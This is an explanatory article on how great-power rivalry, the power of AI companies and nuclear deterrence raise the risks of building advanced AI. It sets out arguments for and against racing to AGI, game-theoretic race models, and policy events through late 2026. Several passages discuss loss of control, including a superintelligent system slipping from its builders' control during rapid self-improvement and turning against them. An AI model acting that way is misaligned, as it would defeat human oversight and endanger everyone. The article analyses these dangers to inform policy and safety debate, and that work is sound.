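# Rivalry between states, the power of AI companies and nuclear weapons as risk factors in the development of advanced AI

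## What a risk factor is, and who builds advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general.) Much of the writing on the dangers of such systems concerns whether they will have the goals their builders intended, and whether people could still correct or stop them if they did not. Other work examines the conditions around the builders, since a developer may know how to proceed carefully and still not do so. The usual worry is a race, in which each side speeds up because it fears that the other will get there first. Three conditions matter most here: competition between great powers, above all the United States and China; the struggle for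 power between governments and AI companies; and the effect of AI on nuclear deterrence and command.

### Risk factors

None of these conditions is a catastrophe in itself, but each may make one more likely. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a condition a risk factor. His 2020 book *The Precipice* is about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Researchers in that field usually sort the risks by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics or AI. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that this sorting hides "various cross-cutting factors" that may pose no existential risk alone but still raise the total. The idea comes from public health, where researchers count ill health by disease but also estimate how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking is not a disease, but it increases the number of cancers and heart attacks.

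Ord's main example is great-power war. The atomic bomb was developed during such a war, and friction between great powers drove the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. A risk factor's contribution is the difference between the total risk as things stand and the total risk in a world without that factor. Ord guesses that ruling out great-power war would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. He puts that risk at about one in six, so great-power war accounts for roughly 1.7 percentage points, more than he assigns to all natural dangers together.

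In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord recalls having put the existential risk over the same hundred years at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. Nuclear weapons can therefore account for only a small part of the risk he attributes to great-power war. Most of it must come through other dangers that war makes worse, and AI is the largest danger on his list.

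Nobody has a way to test these numbers. *Great power conflict*, a profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a best guess of between 0.05% and 2% for an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century. That is a forty-fold range for a narrower quantity than Ord's, which also includes catastrophes that war only contributes to. In the book, Ord called great-power war this decade "almost unthinkable". By the time of the talk, he thought that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to the brink and that warhead stockpiles would probably grow. He also thought the new race among the largest technology companies was bad for AI safety, though he did not think any of his rounded estimates had moved far.

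### Structural risk

When the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), analysts divided the harms of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes the incentives and power of the people around it, including people who are competent and mean well.

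Their illustration is the European railway system of 1914. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. One prominent reading is that this helped turn a crisis into a general war, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. The accompanying test is whether the danger would fall if one person or firm behaved differently. If it would stay much the same, the cause is structural, as with an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope explains more than whatever set the snow moving. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described his own industry in similar terms. In an essay quoted by Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull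 ahead".

AI can change the structure, and the structure can make AI more dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the second effect with the crash in early 2018 in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt that they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash would ordinarily be classified as an accident, but competition contributed to it, so the categories overlap. It is only one case, but investigators documented it, so it is better supported than the railway example.

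A risk factor is any condition that makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to, and it need not involve AI (Ord counts climate change as one). Structural risk, by contrast, is one way in which AI and its surroundings produce harm. An AI race between states is both a risk factor and a structural risk. It is also harder to fix than the pressure on Uber's engineers, because a legislature or a court can change the rules for every firm in a country, but no authority has that power over states.

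### The security dilemma and nuclear deterrence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest example of AI changing a structure comes from nuclear strategy, and the argument over AI rivalry uses three ideas from that field.

The security dilemma begins when a state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour can only guess at its intentions, and most weapons that defend can also attack, so the neighbour arms too. Both have spent money and are less safe, though neither wanted a fight. The problem is worst where defence looks like offence and where striking first gives an advantage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether AI will make it worse by blurring the line between defensive and offensive steps or by making competition look winner-take-all. They point to cyber operations, where states already feel pressure to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins. The targeted state can't easily tell such a precaution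 from the first move of an attack.

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. In an invented example, a state has 400 warheads. If a surprise attack destroys 90% of them, 40 survive, and no rational government would risk that retaliation. If it destroys 99.5%, two survive, and missile defences might stop those. An attack is more tempting when fewer warheads would survive it, which is why states put warheads on submarines and mobile launchers. AI might improve the processing of sensor data, which could let one state track these. A state that felt exposed would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive, and the war that followed might involve no AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said in 2019 that the plausibility of this remained to be seen.

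Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on, order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. It has to guarantee that the weapons fire when the legitimate leader gives the order and that they never fire otherwise, and steps that strengthen one guarantee tend to weaken the other. Short warning times make this harder, since a missile flies between continents in about half an hour. Submarines do not deter an attack if orders cannot reach them, so a threat to the command system also threatens the second strike, the state's ability to retaliate. There is a separate dispute over whether AI should be used in that system to sort warnings or advise the people who decide.

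### From rivalry to catastrophe, step by step

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) combines Ord's concept with the structural one and diagrams how AI could contribute to known sources of existential risk. The diagram starts from AI's effects on information and on relationships between states, between states and corporations, and between states and citizens. The position paper offers a hypothesis and some plausible causal routes, without estimating probabilities or testing the hypothesis. It considers harm from AI that already exists or has a clear path to deployment, and includes AGI only as one of the dangers that today's AI might worsen.

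Rivalry between states could lead to nuclear war in several steps. First, AI unsettles the balance between two powers, or leaders believe that it does. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen stress that the belief is enough. A sense of an arms race then takes hold, which obstructs cooperation, weakens the incentive to take precautions and draws money into weapons. If the two states have nuclear arms and the competition turns military, a first strike becomes more likely. Shifts in cyber power, which change what each side can hide or steal, may add to the danger. The early steps are well argued, but the last, from military competition to a launch, gets little more than a sentence. The argument about second-strike forces supports that step better.

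Some companies are large enough to challenge states. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recall that when Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. They suggest that a state and a multinational with large AI spending could enter an arms race, and that both might cut corners on safety. If this continued until someone built AGI, deploying it could be catastrophic. They thought it unlikely "at this date" that a race involving a company could lead directly to armed conflict. However, the diagram, as they describe it, leaves out this route to unsafe AI and links the relationship between states and corporations only to compromised political decision-making, through lobbying and fights over regulation.

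Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen judged rivalry between states the most important relationship to study, since it bears on five of the six sources of risk in their diagram. Counting these links doesn't measure how strong each one is, and they call such comparisons speculative at best. The paper's list of technology corporations that have risen to great power is also dated. It includes Facebook, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Netflix and Twitter, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

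### Who builds, supplies and governs AI in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the frontier developers are companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists three that exist to build models (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and several large technology companies that began building them later, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Gul sees Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as competing for the lead.

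These companies compete for researchers and for compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives tentative estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 | Where it comes from |
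|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | rented from cloud companies |
| Anthropic | probably 1 million or more | rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 600,000 to 700,000 | mostly its own data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | probably under half of Google's 4 million or so | Google's own |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Meta's own, with some rented |

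The rival developers depend on one another. Anthropic rents chips from Google, whose models compete with its own, and in 2026 it also agreed to rent the whole of xAI's first Memphis data centre. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The money involved has made the developers very large companies too. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and Miller's *The chip war's next battleground* includes it among the American AI companies worth more than $1 trillion.

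China has more developers, and most are smaller. Gul names Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, along with many younger firms such as MiniMax and StepFun. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and the food-delivery company Meituan released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul calls DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI minor players, which may be true of their size but not of their models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the Chinese field on the index that Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* uses. Chinese developers trail the American ones by some months. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing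 power. Most Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download.

Both countries' developers depend on a few chip suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* reports Epoch AI's estimates of the total computing power of the chips that the major makers shipped between April and June 2026. Nvidia's share was 62.5%, Google's was 25.4%, Amazon and AMD had between 4% and 5% each, and the Chinese company Huawei had 3.2%. Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026) cites figures from the consultancy IDC showing that Nvidia shipped 34% of the AI chips that went to Chinese data centres in the first half of the year and Huawei 28%, though these figures count units rather than computing power. Outlook India's *The AI Race* explains that Nvidia designs its chips but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and that TSMC depends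 on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A government that can pressure one of these firms can slow a rival's whole industry.

Governments put pressure on these companies. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department introduced broad export controls, which are limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models abroad, and the US and Dutch governments keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. In January 2026 the US government loosened the controls by approving sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but in November it tightened the rules on renting computing power in overseas data centres to Chinese firms. The Chinese government also restricts this trade. It told the country's AI companies to hold off buying the H200, to protect Chinese chipmakers, and Exame reports that some 600,000 of the chips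 were waiting in Hong Kong for its permission.

Governments can refuse to buy or use a developer's products. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports, citing a US government notice, that the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. This can happen to American companies too, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models showed. Relations between the US and China were meanwhile getting worse. Miller notes that their November summit in Shenzhen ended without an extension of the trade truce that expires in January 2027.

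### Four views and five questions

People who agree that these conditions matter draw different conclusions from them. Some hold that the United States and its allies should build AGI before their rivals do, because a lead would buy time for safety and keep the technology out of authoritarian hands. Others answer that racing is self-defeating, because haste makes people more likely to lose control of the systems and a frightened rival may attack before it falls behind. A third view, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposes that states deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening sabotage. A fourth is that companies drive the race more than states do and use talk of rivalry with China as an excuse. The four views depend on five questions: whether competition makes developers less careful; whether China is racing to AGI and the United States can keep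 a lead; whether governments control AI companies or the reverse; whether AI makes nuclear war more likely; and what regulators can do, including whether parties to an agreement could verify one another's compliance.

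## The case for building AGI before rivals do

Supporters of racing argue that somebody will build AGI fairly soon, that whoever builds it first may gain power over everyone else, and that an authoritarian government should not be first. They do not usually claim that speed is safe. In their view, if the democracies held back, they would only change who wins. They also argue that democracies that stay well ahead can slow down when the work becomes dangerous and can offer their rivals terms.

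Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early, full statement of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* essays of June 2024. That October, Amodei, who runs one of the companies in the race, published a milder version in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The US government has since adopted much but not all of the argument.

### The power of being first

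Aschenbrenner expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, and superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage, one so large that rivals could no longer resist or catch up. A country could run billions of AI scientists and make a century of military progress in less than ten years. Robots would then automate its factories, allowing it to outproduce everyone else.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as a historical comparison. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was decades ahead in sensors, guided weapons and stealth. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make a war as one-sided, and that a few months might be enough if progress is very fast. He expects such a lead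 to defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and mass-produced interceptors would stop any remaining missiles.

The Gulf War supports only part of this argument. It shows that decades of better equipment can decide a conventional war against a country without nuclear weapons, but nobody has yet seen a lead of a year or two in AI produce an equipment gap that large. Aschenbrenner grants that unknown frictions could slow things down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing and cites sceptics who point to one such friction, that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic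 bomb, and might not keep one on advanced AI unless the advantage were decisive at once. Amodei claims less than Aschenbrenner. He wants a coalition of democracies to have "robust military superiority", and thinks even a temporary advantage would be worth having.

### Why it matters who wins

Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that never ends. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or stage a coup. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with obedient machines, watch every citizen and test their loyalty with near-perfect lie detectors. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he thinks its record at home, including the camps for Uyghurs, is reason enough not to take the chance. Amodei also worries about propaganda and surveillance. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy by itself, so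 he concludes that people who want that outcome will have to fight for it.

Aschenbrenner says he believes in freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and free societies can find and correct their mistakes. The case for building AGI first therefore doesn't rest only on a belief that Western values are correct. Preferring free societies for this reason is still a value judgement, though people with very different politics could share it.

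Aschenbrenner offers much less support for the claim that a rival would build AGI less safely. He imagines China stealing an American model and then overtaking the United States by being less careful. But he also acknowledges that the Chinese Communist Party might decide AI threatens its rule and regulate it heavily, which would make China more cautious than the United States.

### Why holding back might lose the lead

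A side that holds back loses its lead only if the other side is close behind and keeps going. In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged Chinese models at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs. He thought China could still catch up by building power plants and data centres faster, and by stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. He expected this effort to begin in earnest once China's leaders understood how AGI would affect their power. More than two years later, Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Amodei's warning about Chinese projects applies only to a slowdown longer than the American lead, so it does not rule out a shorter one.

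An agreement to slow down together would avoid the problem, but Aschenbrenner doubts that it would last. He contrasts it with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but each kept thousands of warheads. A side that cheated by building more weapons still could not escape retaliation, so it gained little. If a few months' lead in AGI were decisive, a secret crash programme could win outright, and each side would expect the other to start one. This argument weakens if the advantage from AGI is smaller or slower to develop, because cheating would then gain less and an agreement would be easier to keep.

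Others deny that safety rules significantly reduce the American lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) recommends that the United States protect its advantage in compute and keep its secrets from Chinese spies, and treats safety bills such as California's SB 53 as a separate, smaller issue.

### What a lead is for

Aschenbrenner takes loss of control seriously. He expects that developers may need to stop for about six months at the most dangerous stage, or put a large share of their compute into alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their builders intended. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months and still be a year and a half ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not stop. This is why he says every month of lead matters for safety, and why he wants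 American companies to guard their models much better, since a thief who copied a model would wipe out the lead at once.

The other use of a lead is diplomatic. Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of weapons. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology and backed the rules with its own military power. In Amodei's version, which he calls an "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then offer the benefits of AI to every country that supported it, until even its opponents were better off accepting its terms.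 He hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

Months spent on safety are no longer available for convincing a rival that it has lost. A rival that believes it is losing may attack, and Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer the deal partly to prevent a last attempt at sabotage. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's politics.

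### From essays to government policy

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made racing to AGI its top recommendation. The commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it described as matching or beating people in every cognitive domain, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the military software company Palantir, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. The journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare".

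The Trump administration did not set up that programme, but it adopted the language. It published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026) attacking the policy, the plan lists more than 90 measures, and David Sacks, who coordinated it, said that the United States had to win to remain the leading economic and military power. In November 2025 Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission to use AI for scientific research. The order describes a race for global technological dominance and compares the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Both documents concern AI and technology broadly, so they are better evidence that the government wants to lead than that it has a plan for AGI.

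Trump made this case bluntly in September 2026. When a reporter asked him on the 13th whether the industry should slow down, as Amodei had urged the day before, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said that winning would help with the risks. At the United Nations nine days later, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. He also spoke there of winning "super intelligence", by which he meant AI in general. By the end of the month he was saying that the race would have a winner and a loser, with no second place. He gave no deadline or conditions for winning, according to MK's *Назван исход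 гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026).

In between, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes it as one of several modest steps from a summit without major breakthroughs. He evidently does not think racing rules out all cooperation.

Still, Trump's version of the argument leaves out a part that Aschenbrenner considered essential. Aschenbrenner wants a lead so that developers can stop without falling behind. Trump says that the dangers "won't happen", which would leave developers no reason to stop.

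### Facts and values

Most of the premises are empirical, including several that supporters treat as obvious.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| The first to build AGI may gain a decisive advantage | Empirical forecast | Aschenbrenner; in looser terms, Amodei and Trump |
| An authoritarian rival would use it to entrench its rule and dominate others | Empirical | Aschenbrenner, Amodei |
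| A rival would build it less safely | Empirical | Aschenbrenner, as a possibility |
| Slowing down alone gives away the lead | Empirical | Aschenbrenner, Trump; Amodei, if the slowdown exceeds the lead |
| The leader will spend part of its lead on safety | Empirical, about a future political choice | Aschenbrenner |
| The leader can negotiate from strength | Empirical | Aschenbrenner, Amodei |
| Preventing authoritarian domination justifies some added risk of losing control of AI | Value judgement | Implied by anyone who accepts that racing adds such a risk |

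An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the last row. If racing cut the chance of permanent authoritarian domination by 10 percentage points and raised the chance of losing control of AI by 4, it would be worthwhile only if domination were more than 0.4 times as bad as loss of control. Two people could accept both numbers and still disagree, because one regards a lasting dictatorship as almost as bad as extinction and the other thinks that people could eventually overthrow it. Aschenbrenner's empirical claim that AI could make a dictatorship permanent is therefore very important to the argument.

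Aschenbrenner's record gives some idea of how far to trust the empirical premises. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that his 2024 forecasts have been more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, Aschenbrenner expected governments to tighten security, but the United States loosened some export controls. Two of the premises, on the leader's restraint and on a bargain from strength, are political forecasts. The premise about the rival could also become true because people act on it, since China's leaders can read American calls for a Manhattan Project and might respond to them. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing the race as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world it predicts more likely.

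### Speed as a way to reduce uncertainty

The political scientist Sarah Kreps also favours moving quickly, but to make rivals less afraid of each other rather than to help one side win. Her chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection, builds on the security dilemma. Progress in AI is harder to inspect than missile stockpiles because it sits in private code, data and computing clusters. Kreps therefore thinks that the period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because governments have to guess how far the others have got. On this argument, reaching AGI sooner would shorten that period. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly unsure of each other between 1945 and 1962, when they went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

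Kreps also expects AGI to be useful in a crisis, more as a forecasting tool than as a weapon. Leaders could ask it how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to their own economy. Governments and companies would each run their own systems but agree on common assumptions and formats for testing them. If the rivals' forecasts roughly matched, each side would be less likely to misread the other.

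The argument assumes that governments can see some of each other's progress, for example through published evaluations, the size of computing clusters or their energy use. Kreps acknowledges that this is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that opens up while its rival hides may fall behind, and she thinks China might prefer secrecy. She answers that states can open up in small steps that others can check, and that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic miscalculation. She also accepts that AI forecasts will sometimes be wrong and that errors could drive escalation, so she wants militaries to test the systems early and agree on what to do when they fail.

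This argument depends more on transparency than on speed. A fast, secret race would leave governments just as ignorant and give them less time to find out. The editors of the collection ask whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely, and a president who describes a race with no second place gives rivals little reason to be open. Kreps herself rejects the idea of AGI as "a secret weapon for whoever gets there first". She also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long uncertain period to shorten. Brundage predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and hurrying gains little.

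### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

A government that races to build AGI because it fears a rival may never feel safe enough to stop. It can't be sure how far behind the rival is, and it believes that losing would be a disaster, so it has a reason to keep every month of its lead. In *Contain and verify*, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team argues that getting powerful AI first is not enough for a good outcome. Companies are also tempted to keep racing. Brundage points out that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

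Aschenbrenner agrees that a narrow lead leaves little room to slow down, and says that with a lead of only two months the United States would almost certainly race "no holds barred". He proposes building a larger lead and using it to slow down in the middle of the period when AI is rapidly improving AI. On that view, a refusal to slow down years earlier does not show that the United States would refuse at that point.

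The events of September 2026 are a partial test of this strategy. One reason Amodei gave for slowing down was that, since about the summer, AI systems at Anthropic had been doing more and more to help develop their successors. That looks like the start of the stage at which Aschenbrenner thought a pause might be necessary. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with Amodei. Trump told the United Nations that the United States led China "by a lot", according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*, and still refused to slow development. Another president might decide differently. But the government did not use its lead to slow down even in the situation the strategy was meant for, when a country believes it is well ahead and its own developers are asking for time.

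### A monopoly at home

Aschenbrenner's account of permanent dictatorship applies to the United States as well as China, since a robot army that obeys one leader and cannot mutiny could keep a dictator in power in either country. Amodei returned to the problem in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder's summary, he wants democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he worries about too few "fingers on the button". When machines carry out orders, a leader needs fewer people's cooperation to abuse power, so fewer people are in a position to refuse.

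The best reply to the concern that a monopoly on AGI could lead to dictatorship is that the risk is lower in a democracy, which already has elections, courts and a free press, than in a country already ruled by a dictator. Aschenbrenner relies on the American constitution and on people with different values keeping one another in check. Amodei would spread the power across a coalition of states.

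Even so, constitutional checks have always depended partly on officials and soldiers who could refuse orders, and AGI could make those people unnecessary. Aschenbrenner himself writes that anyone who held this power would find it hard to resist using it. He also proposed that the US government take over the leading AI companies, which would put the technology under a single executive branch. According to Common Dreams, Trump said on 14 September that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president.

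Leaving AGI with private companies does not solve the problem either. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that same month of "an extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few corporations and individuals, quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. A single, secure lead best allows a pause for safety, but it is also the most dangerous kind to leave in the hands of one leader. Dividing control among several governments or companies would make a domestic autocrat less likely, but each would have a smaller lead and a competitor to worry about.

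## The case that racing to AGI defeats its own purpose

Most opponents of racing accept part of Aschenbrenner's argument. Several grant, at least for the sake of argument, that advanced AI could give one country a decisive advantage and that governments would do a great deal to avoid losing. They think these premises show that countries should not race, because a race would make war, loss of control and autocracy more likely, even for the winner. Part of their case comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

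### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s; otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

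A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e, its "enmity", is how much it loses when a rival wins safely. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful the trailing team can overtake it by being less careful. To win, the trailing team has to set its own safety just below s − d, where s is the leader's safety. It then expects a payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects s × (1 − e). It will therefore cut corners and overtake whenever

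s − d > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The safest level at which the leader still wins is s = d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1. This is the same formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.3 it produces these results:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (0.3/e) | Chance of disaster | Trailing team's payoff if it overtakes | Trailing team's payoff if it lets the leader win |
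|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 70% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns match because the leader goes exactly as far as it can without tempting the other team. The lead is the same in every row, yet the risk nearly triples as enmity grows. Nobody knows how to measure a real country's lead or enmity on this scale, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model is useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk.

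### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill decides the race. A low µ means that a team can make up for a lack of skill by skipping precautions, and this always makes the race more dangerous. Setting µ = 2 and e = 1 in their formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

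| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With µ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

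Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams were safest when they knew nothing about anyone's capability, since a team that can't see a close rival has less reason to respond to one. This seems to contradict Kreps, who wants governments to see more of each other's progress so that they are less afraid.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot make agreements, whereas the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) respond to each other over time. They may keep to a moderate pace because each knows that if it sped up, the other would too. But a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys the result. The longer deployment takes, the bigger the lead the firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder the moderate pace is to keep. Information about a rival can therefore start a sprint if the two sides have no understanding with each other, but help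 to prevent one if they do.

### What the model implies about a lead

Supporters of racing can also use the formula, since a larger lead makes the winner safer. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% risk of disaster, a lead of 0.6 leaves 40%, and a lead of 1 leaves none. This is a simple form of Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead gives time for safety.

However, the leader's safety depends on the ratio of its lead, d, to enmity, e, so halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Only the trailing team's enmity matters, so even a leader with excellent values has to cut corners if its rival is desperate not to lose. A country that doubled its lead and made its rival twice as afraid of defeat would be no safer than before. And it can double its lead only if the rival does not speed up too.

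Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China would also reduce enmity if China believed it, but he wants to make the offer only when most of the race is over.

### Three dangers on the way to winning

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take two premises from people who want to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival. Without defending either premise, Katzke and Futerman ask what would follow if both were true, and find three dangers that a state would have to overcome to win.

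The first danger is war between great powers. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have a reason to attack the project while it still could. It might use cyberattacks, or strike data centres and chip factories with conventional weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

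- China does not understand what superintelligence would mean. In that case China is not racing, and the main reason for the United States to race disappears.
- The United States hides the project. This is unlikely to work, because the project would need a great many chips, researchers and power supplies that others could observe.
- China thinks it is likely enough to win that it does not need to attack. This requires a very close race, which leaves no spare months to spend on safety.

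Espionage creates a similar problem. If China can steal American models, it keeps up, and the United States gains little by racing. If it cannot, it has more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less certain that a trailing state would attack. States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have started wars before, but politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power to stop work that looks harmless. They think an attack would be most likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. They add that each side could misjudge the other's AI, so both could enter a crisis believing that they would win. (MAIM's open threats of sabotage are a separate proposal.)

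Loss of control is the second danger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that the belief in a decisive advantage makes it both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its own builder if the builder lost control of it. The advantage would also have to arrive quickly, because slow progress would give rivals time to copy the leader or stop it. But control is hardest when progress is rapid, since a method that works on one generation of AI may fail on a far more capable one, and developers would have little time to find another.

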